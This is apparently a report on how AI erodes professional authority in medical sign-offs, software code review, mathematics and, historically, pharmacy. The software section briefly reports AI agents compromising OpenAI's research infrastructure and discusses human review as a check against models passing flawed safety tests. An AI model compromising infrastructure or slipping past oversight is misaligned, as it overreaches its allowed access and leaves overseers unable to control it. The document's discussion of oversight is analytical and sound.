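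In June 2026 members of Congress asked Medicare for the number of approvals, refusals and appeals in each state, in a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026). Meyer and Rowan would have expected such figures to be hard to obtain. The following month the Senate voted along party lines to let the trial continue, as Olsen (2026) describes in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

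### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval in Utah

Utah has chosen to let software make some medical decisions without a doctor's signature. It had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages of supervision:

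| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it before the patient gets it |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The physician can correct it, perhaps after the patient has started treatment |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | The physician sees it only if it is in the sample |

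If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first two stages, the results only put an upper limit on the true rate. After 100 patients, that limit is about 3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician would recognise every mistake and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

The weekly sample, like Vara's monitoring of its mammogram software, is better at detecting a general decline than a single mistake. In a hypothetical example, if the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20, a single wrong prescription has a 5% chance of being checked. But the physician can spend a reasonable amount of time on each of the 20, and nobody has to pretend that a doctor considered the other 380.

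### Keeping the signature or dropping it

Even a poor sign-off rule has some benefit for patients. Without the promise of a doctor's decision, the patients suing Cigna might have had no case left, since the court had dismissed their claim for the money. Such a rule can also lead to real reviews, as it seems to have done in Texas. But a doctor's name on a refusal letter suggests that a doctor considered the case, and patients who believe it may be less inclined to appeal. Nolla's patients can get treatment without a doctor's visit, and the state has at least been open about how little a doctor will eventually check. Acne creams are fairly safe drugs to try this with, but the results may be of little use in judging riskier ones.

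Signing preserves doctors' legal claim to the decision and presumably some well-paid jobs, but it may damage the standing that makes their signatures valuable. One former Cigna doctor called the system "very frustrating", and van Terheyden said it felt wrong to him as a physician. Utah's approach may leave far less work for doctors, since one physician could supervise a very large number of prescriptions, but those who remain would at least be using their judgement.

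When a doctor spends about a second signing a refusal, the insurer gets a decision that looks lawful and a named person to share the blame if it is wrong. The insurer also risks a lawsuit like the one against Cigna. A company in Nolla's position instead needs the state's permission and has to show that its software works, which is harder than hiring someone to sign. Honest insurers might even prefer this arrangement, because they could stop paying for reviews that change nothing.

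If the law allowed it, insurers could also combine the two approaches by openly letting software refuse simple claims and having doctors review appeals. If 5% of Cigna's 300,000 refusals had been appealed, about eight full-time doctors could have spent ten minutes on each appeal, compared with about 156 doctors to spend ten minutes on every refusal. But many patients with a good case never appeal, so the doctors would also need to check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

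## Software engineering: reviewing code the machine wrote

Few countries require a licensed person to approve software before anyone uses it, so software engineers have no equivalent of the doctor's legally required signature, and their employers decide who checks what. Most companies keep their code in a shared repository. Engineers submit changes for review, and accepting a change is called merging. Until recently, the engineer who submitted a change had usually written it.

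### From writing code to approving it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at the company, which makes the AI model Claude. Until 2023 its engineers wrote code much as engineers did anywhere else. They then began asking chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their files. In 2025 they started using agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps, to edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

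Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because a few very heavy users can raise an average without affecting the typical engineer. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four,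 which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

| Step | Around 2024 | Late 2026, at the leading AI companies | Does a person still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Engineer or manager | Engineer or manager | Yes |
| Choosing the method | Engineer | Often the agent | Less and less |
| Writing and testing | Engineer, with some pasted snippets | Mostly the agent | Rarely |
| Reviewing | Usually a colleague | Software first, then an engineer | Only if the engineer understands the change |
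| Merging and releasing | Engineer | Engineer, often at the agent's request | Formally yes, but it depends on the review |

People have kept the most control over the first step, high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced.

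Even this control may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows fast improvement at a kind of decision that people had kept, though not that Claude has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

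### Why uneven reliability keeps some authority real

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). About 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close direction. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

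OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In November, without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

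Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks of each kind. At those rates the agents fail at 96 of the 200, and 75 of the failures are in the serving code. A researcher who approved everything would accept nearly as many failures as successes. One who knew where agents are weak could check only the serving code and still examine 78% of the failures. Deciding what to delegate and what to check therefore takes expertise. That expertise may also account for some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the year and its researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents could do.

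These rates overstate how much depends on human judgement, because some failures, such as a program that crashes at once, take no expertise to notice. The researcher's authority is also temporary if it rests only on the agents' mistakes. If agents succeeded 99% of the time in every kind of work, the researcher would be in much the same position as a radiologist who checks drafts that are nearly all correct.

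### Engineers who lost the part they identified with

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, September 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company's products support public health, government administration and taxation, so mistakes can be serious. It had begun promoting AI about a year earlier. It didn't require anyone to use AI, but it asked staff to rate themselves on a five-level scale of "AI maturity" and hoped they would reach the upper levels.

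The interviews lasted about 50 minutes on average. The researchers drew their themes from the transcripts rather than from an existing theory, and 12 participants later commented on the findings. The researchers identified five psychological burdens. One, craft identity disruption, is the difficulty of keeping a professional identity built over years of practice when AI does the work that defined the profession. One engineer said that writing code "is sort of who I was", and that he now prompts an AI and reads what it produces. The other four are a loss of meaning and satisfaction, anxiety about being responsible for code one can't fully vouch for, the mental effort of checking it, and distress at never knowing which skills will still be useful.

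The table shows how many people in each role mentioned each cost at least once.

| Role | Craft identity | Meaning | Accountability | Mental effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Architects (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Testers (3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Senior managers (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Alami and colleagues suggest that the harm depends less on how much people use AI than on how far it takes over the work that uses their expertise. Testers had always evaluated other people's code, and architects still decided how the parts of a system should fit together. The testers worried instead about losing their jobs, and one said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect".

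The engineers' unanimity is less striking given how the study was done. The interviewers asked participants about their concerns and how it felt to be responsible for code they hadn't written, so most engineers were likely to mention some anxiety. The participants were also volunteers, and 19 of the 21 had worked in the industry for at least ten years, so they had more of an old craft to lose. The contrast between roles is more informative, though the study included only three architects and three testers.

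These engineers mostly didn't oppose AI. Some tried to keep their skills, including one who started each day coding by hand. Others decided that their job had always been to deliver software, not code. But one engineer, when asked how he dealt with the added mental burden, replied, "I don't. I just keep going."

### Engineers who gain from directing agents

One architect was delighted to suddenly have a developer "in my back pocket" to build prototypes, but he also complained that AI was taking away the fun parts of his work and had made him "just a prompt monkey". A test engineer was happier, because AI pointed out gaps in her tests and she still decided what was worth testing. Another participant said AI had removed the stress of not knowing how to do a task, although he then worried about whether he could stand behind the result.

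At Anthropic, agents have let engineers take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic quotes one employee, who hadn't written any code for about five months, calling the change "a crazy adventure".

OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports. This shows how useful they find agents, but not how much they enjoy the work. People at AI companies have also chosen to build this technology, so they may like it more than engineers elsewhere do. Usage figures don't measure satisfaction well either. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with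 it, but some may have employers who rate their AI maturity.

Derber's distinction between means and ends helps explain why the same tool pleases some engineers and depresses others. Engineers who mainly wanted the software to exist now have more control over ends, because a small team can build much more, while those who loved writing it have lost control over the means. Most people presumably care about both, as the architect did.

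Even engineers who enjoy directing agents may lose some standing among their colleagues. Requests for help are one way experts learn that their colleagues value their skill. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. An Anthropic employee described each small favour that Claude does instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

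### Fewer tasks for beginners

New engineers at Anthropic usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior engineers decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are best at the tasks beginners used to learn on. OpenAI described its goal for 2026 as an automated research "intern" and announced in September that it had reached that goal.

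A company could respond by hiring fewer beginners. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that adverts for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising in early 2026, and that British and American employment statistics showed little effect from AI. But those adverts cover every level of experience, so junior jobs may have become scarcer even as the total rose. Agents have also improved a great deal since then.

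Beginners who do get hired have to choose between working fast and learning. The only junior engineer in the Danish study limited how much he delegated to AI because he thought he would forget some of his skills if he used it too much, but an employer who measures his output may not reward him for this.

### How carefully anyone reads the code

It would be easier to tell whether code review is becoming ceremonial with data on how long engineers spend on each change, how often they approve one without comment, and how many defects they miss. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cover how much agents do and how often they succeed, but they do suggest that there is little time for review. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October, so a researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

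Some engineers in the Danish study reviewed closely. One read the AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and another said the work would be much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code. But people rarely volunteer that they skim, so interviews probably overstate how carefully engineers review.

The best evidence on missed defects comes from code that people wrote. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat site. Human checking had missed all of those bugs, so the automated reviewer would have helped, though most of them would still have got through. Because the test started from bugs that had caused incidents, it can't measure how many false alarms the reviewer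 raises or how many of Claude's mistakes human reviewers catch.

### Reviewers as a check on the AI itself

Engineers at AI companies review code that helps to train, test and monitor the next model. If they miss a flaw in a safety test, a dangerous model could pass it and then help to write later tests. By contrast, when a doctor at an insurer signs off on a claim without reading it, the harm falls mainly on the patient. According to Huamani, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. The company warned that models that speed up their own development could become harder to understand or control.

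In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company doesn't credit code reviewers with the discovery, but the episode shows that people still had the authority to stop the work and were willing to use it.

Outsiders can do only part of the checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence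 METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Automated reviewers can read far more code than people can, but a Claude reviewer may miss the same errors as the Claude that wrote the code. Counting its approval as fully independent would repeat the mistake of the radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Human reviewers are likely to make different mistakes, so they could be worth keeping even if they rarely overrule the software.

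Engineers can review machine-written code properly only if they understand what they are approving. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that state can still refuse to merge changes but has little basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

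## Mathematics: when proofs no longer need mathematicians

Mathematicians are in a better position than an engineer who approves code without understanding it and has to hope that it works. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true even when nobody understands why. In 2026 AI produced such proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

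Mathematicians' authority came from being the only people who could prove hard theorems, and from running the journals that accept or reject proofs. They have no licence or reserved title. Universities hire them largely for their published results, and being the first to prove something matters a great deal.

### The results of 2026

The list of the year's breakthroughs in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) starts in May, when an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which said, roughly, that a simple test shows when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett (2026) points out in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*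 that a few months earlier, such a result could have won a young mathematician a coveted permanent-track job.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. A controversy over authorship began immediately, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). In October the company released 722 mathematics papers together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

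Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude.

### What is left for the referee

Before a journal publishes a paper, referees, usually other mathematicians, judge whether it is correct, new and interesting. Checking a long proof can take them months, and they can still miss a mistake. Lean, a language for formal proofs, can take over most of this checking. The author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

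The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask before trusting a Lean check, particularly if AI wrote the code.

| Question | What can go wrong | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? | The code proves something easier or different | An expert who reads the definitions |
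| Does the code compile? | Files are missing, or an ordinary computer runs out of memory | A large enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The author has added an extra assumption | Software that compares statements and lists assumptions |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | The kernel accepts a false step | Other checking programs, written independently |

Only the question of whether the formal statement matches the intended one clearly needs a mathematician. Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement can look right but be wrong. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful even though it is false.

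Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who assumed that having Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about one time in eight. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

How much a person has to read depends on the definitions, not on the length of the proof. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 (2%) contain the relevant definitions. Even so, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups.

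The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The proof has about 17 million lines, so a referee who spent ten seconds on each would need about 24 working years. A day after the proof's release, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted it.

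A referee who signed to confirm that this proof was correct would have a ceremonial role. But referees still need judgement to decide whether a result is new, whether it belongs in a journal and whether anyone can learn from the write-up. People have also begun using AI to referee human work. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

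Even specialists in formal proof have lost work to AI. Buzzard was formalising Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model finished first, as he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Such specialists still have some influence over standards. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, announced a new registry of Lean-checked results in *Palomar* (2026) and is an adviser to it. The registry is meant to help non-experts tell whether code proves what its authors claim. If such bodies succeed, a few experts will set the rules for checking proofs, much as Freidson expected leading doctors to do in medicine, while ordinary referees will have less to check.

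### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

A paper of 23 November 2026 by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song is a good example of how mathematicians and AI now divide the work. Suppose a company wants to connect some towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. If the possible links form a single ring, the company only has to leave out the most expensive one, which takes m − 1 comparisons to find among m links. Khanna and his co-authors settled an open question by proving that, for any network, a method that makes no random choices can find the minimum spanning tree in a number of steps proportional to m.

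The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers described the main ideas in their paper as "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Others built on the result within about a week. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that another researcher put the guaranteed maximum at 944 comparisons per link, and then lowers it to 5.824. Zadeh also proves that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link. Part of this work adapts a technique from the original paper, so its authors had evidently made the AI's ideas clear enough for others to use.

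It is unclear whether the three authors' role was ceremonial. Choosing the problem took little judgement, since it had been open for decades. Lean could in principle take over the verification. Simplifying and clarifying require understanding, but AI can do some of that too. In a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the writer complains that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, and adds that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one and got it. It would help to know how many mistakes the three authors corrected, and whether the AI's own draft would have been as useful to Zadeh.

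Other authors describe a more even division of work with AI. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems whose ideas its authors developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and they verified everything themselves. Two OpenAI models helped with some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), and its authors released Lean files for their main results. Authors who vouch for an AI's proof are in a similar position to a doctor who signs an insurer's refusal, but a proof is public, so anyone can find a mistake in it and embarrass them.

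### What early-career mathematicians said

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, wanted to hear from mathematicians who don't yet have secure jobs. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, they collected answers from 268 at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% graduate students and the rest postdocs. Their article gives the figure on staying in academic mathematics, and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the others.

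| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Motivation to do research | 77% had less | 10% had more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey was not scientifically rigorous. It spread through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. The career question measures only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its October papers, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis,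 so the mood may have worsened since.

The survey also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. Proof digestion is all the work between formally checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, such as giving talks and writing survey articles or textbooks. More than half said no, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Yet when asked what they liked most about mathematics, respondents chose understanding a field deeply, and creating or appreciating beauty, more often than solving problems.

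Some of the written answers suggest why people who value understanding so highly would turn down a career devoted to it. These respondents seem to see understanding as something they gain by finding a proof. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but a person who crosses it has never touched the rock of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Others doubted that the job would exist. One found it hard to imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale, and observed that most of the people promoting it already have tenure.

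Several answers describe a loss of purpose even when careers were going well. One person had written papers based on AI-discovered proofs and said they were good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". Another had spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. A third found it insulting that several professors had asked them to check AI-generated proofs, because this reduced a collaborator to a "machine checker".

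Others were much less troubled. "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine," one wrote. Another thought that if mathematics is beautiful in itself, it is illogical to quit because AI does it better. A third was relieved that the pressure to publish might ease. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written answers they had permission to quote. These answers illustrate the range of opinion well but don't establish how common each view is.

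### What mathematicians think they are for

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He said human mathematicians were "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". He can still prove theorems for pleasure, as correspondence chess players still analyse games. But he no longer expects his proofs to change what people know, and making that kind of difference is half of what this report means by purpose.

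Tao described the change as "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" in a lecture in July. He wanted mathematicians to ask why they do mathematics. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, by apoorvapanidapu, explains that he has elsewhere divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Until recently the same people did all three, so they rarely had to decide which one they valued. Thomas Hales, who works on formal proof, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable. Machine-checked proofs are a great gain by that standard, whoever finds them.

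In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue that mathematicians should give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They want the profession to value understanding, judgement and communication, and to hire people based on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. This answers a respondent to the survey who asked how a hiring committee could recognise talent if an AI can replicate an applicant's papers. A conversation at a blackboard is harder to fake than a paper, but it takes far more time than counting publications.

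Etingof and Gerovitch also give reasons to expect jobs to survive. Students will probably still want human teachers, applications of mathematics will multiply, and some posts depend on endowments that can't fund anything else. The endowments are a weak argument for their larger view, because they may protect salaries even if mathematicians' judgement stops mattering, much as Medicare's payment rule could for radiologists.

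In *On the impact of AI on the mathematical practice*, Rivera (2026) distinguishes mathematics as a profession, with its jobs, prizes and publications, from mathematics as a vocation, the human practice of seeking to understand structure. He expects AI to disrupt the profession but not to change the vocation fundamentally. One reader replied that mathematicians also want the kind of immortality that comes from having their names on theorems, and that losing this could destroy the vocation too. Rivera thought this motive belonged to the profession.

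For many people, a vocation is hard to separate in practice from the salary that supports it. Pierre Deligne, a winner of the Abel Prize, chose mathematics when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing", according to Boston Review. Without a salary, people may still pursue a vocation, but probably not full-time.

Some mathematicians want to resist AI's advance into their field. According to Etingof and Gerovitch's summary, the Leiden Declaration names five values of mathematical research and argues that AI threatens each of them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, attended the workshop that led to the declaration but didn't sign it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he too fears the destruction of mathematical culture but sees no practical way to slow AI down. He imagines mathematicians as curators who choose from a vast number of AI-generated results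 and write books about them, and he would give more credit to those who explain a result than to those who generate it.

Others decline to use AI at all. tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, argues that using a technology is always a choice and points to unions, which keep their bargaining power by punishing members who defy collective decisions. One survey respondent would follow a field-wide rule against AI but feels forced to use it while competitors do. An agreement among mathematicians could remove that pressure, but it wouldn't stop AI companies from publishing. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) also raises the question of whether "AI-vegan" papers are a good use of money if AI does parts of the work better.

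### Whether explaining and choosing problems is a real jurisdiction

Etingof and Gerovitch expect people to keep formulating and ranking questions and explaining the answers, though they concede that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. These tasks are a jurisdiction in Abbott's sense only if others recognise mathematicians' claim to them. If mathematicians are allowed to keep explaining and proposing problems but nobody relies on what they produce, others are honouring that claim only as a courtesy.

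Mathematicians' hold on explanation already looks weak. A day after Alpöge released his proof, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page guide to it, and a day later he had a 265-page version. He states in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide is far from complete, since it reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, and Alpöge says the written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. AI will probably do much of the explaining. Some students in the survey already ask it to take them through papers, and one complained that professors refer students to AI when the students want human help.

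However well AI explains proofs, a society that wants some of its members to understand mathematics still has to train and support them. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* makes a similar case for human mathematicians as stewards of knowledge between generations. But this may require only a few people, and someone has to pay them. In October the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. One critic, quoted by DeepTech, calculated that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

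Mathematicians have a better claim to choosing and steering the work, at least for now. Torres cites a contrast between OpenAI's October results, which came mostly from single prompts, and the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months. Expertise seems to have mattered for the harder problem. But mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so the proof is little evidence of skill at finding new questions. That skill may also depend on experience with proofs. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) describes choosing questions as judgement exercised from within mathematics rather than a talent for managing machines. Students who never struggle with a proof may not develop that judgement.

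Researchers could test both claims. They could give students two explanations of the same proof, one by a mathematician and one by AI alone, and see which group does better on a new problem. They could also let mathematicians and AI systems choose problems separately, then after a few years ask judges who don't know who chose them which problems led to more. If universities start advertising permanent posts for people who mainly explain theorems proved by others or by AI, that would show that mathematicians have real jurisdiction over this work.

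The AI companies' choices also suggest that mathematicians have little say over which problems the largest producers of new theorems attempt. In September, Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reported on a declaration in which Fields medallists described a "severe misalignment" between the industry and their field. They objected to companies using open problems as benchmarks, and more than 7,200 mathematicians signed the declaration within days. OpenAI released its 722 papers the following month, though most of that work may already have been under way.

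## Pharmacy: how an earlier profession lost its core task and found another

Mathematicians don't yet know whether explaining theorems and choosing problems will give them a new role. Pharmacists went through a comparable change in the twentieth century, when factories took over making medicines. They kept their title and licence after machines had taken the work they trained for, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the profession next.

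### How factories took over compounding

In the early twentieth century, a doctor's prescription usually listed several substances, which the pharmacist weighed, mixed and made into pills, a liquid or an ointment. Pharmacists call this compounding. A mistake could poison the patient, who had no way to check the work.

Factories were well suited to making the newer drugs. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Pharmacy in the American Century* (2000), manufacturers introduced more and more synthetic drugs after aspirin, and these were easy to press into tablets. Tablets gradually replaced liquid mixtures of plant extracts. Patients had good reason to welcome the change, because factories could make every dose the same. Doses that pharmacists mixed by hand were more likely to vary, as Meriwether pointed out in *The Role of the State in the Regulation of Pharmacy*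 (1963), a study for Hawaii's legislature.

Savage (1994), in *The Professions in Theory and History*, gives the share of American prescriptions at several dates that needed compounding. Meriwether reports the share that manufacturers prepared, and pharmacists must have prepared the rest.

| Year | Share compounded by pharmacists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 75% | Savage |
| 1945 | 29% | Meriwether |
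| 1950 | 25% | Savage |
| 1960 | about 5% | Meriwether |
| 1962 | 4% | Savage |
| 1973 | under 1% | Savage |

The early figures are the least certain. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Compounding Is Flourishing Once Again* (2005) puts the compounded share at about 60% for the 1930s and 1940s together. Pharmacists later compounded fewer prescriptions, rather than the same number alongside more factory-made drugs. Americans filled 70% more prescriptions in 1960 than in 1948, but if the compounded share fell from about 25% to 5%, the number compounded still dropped by about two-thirds.

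Many pharmacists resisted the shift to commercially made medicines. *Ethical Responsibility in Pharmacy Practice* (Buerki and Vottero, 2002) describes campaigns that urged doctors to prescribe formulas a pharmacist could mix instead of the commercial versions. Pharmacy schools responded by teaching more science, but that didn't help much either. In 1974 Jere Goyan, the dean of one school, said they had produced a generation of pharmacists with arcane knowledge "for which, to put it politely, they found little use".

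Compounding survives as a speciality. *Snapshot of Pharmacy Compounding in America*, published by the trade body APC, roughly estimates that it accounts for 1% to 3% of American prescriptions.

### A licence to count and label

Pharmacists kept their title and, except for doctors who dispensed to their own patients, remained the only people legally allowed to dispense prescription drugs. That right became more valuable as the skill behind it disappeared. A 1938 federal law unintentionally divided drugs into those anyone could buy and those that required a prescription, which Savage says guaranteed pharmacies an income. In 1931 fewer than 1% of pharmacies earned half their revenue from prescriptions, but by 1962 a quarter did. Like radiologists' salaries, this income was not a reliable measure of how much the experts decided.

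Pharmacists decided less and less. They had traditionally judged for themselves whether to refill a patient's medicine, but from 1952 the federal Durham–Humphrey Amendment prohibited refills unless the prescriber authorised them. Most states also barred pharmacists from substituting one version of a drug for another. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy calls this the period of "count and pour" practice, and *Towards a Greater Professional Standing* labels the years from 1950 to 1979 the "Lick, Stick, Pour and More Era".

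The profession's own rules kept pharmacists from offering advice instead. The American Pharmaceutical Association's 1952 code of ethics told pharmacists not to discuss a prescribed medicine's contents or effects with patients, and to refer any questions to the prescribing doctor or dentist. Buerki and Vottero trace the ban back to the code of 1922, so the shift to factory-made medicines didn't cause it. Pharmacists had deferred to doctors on this point while they still had a craft of their own, but the ban hurt them much more once that craft was gone.

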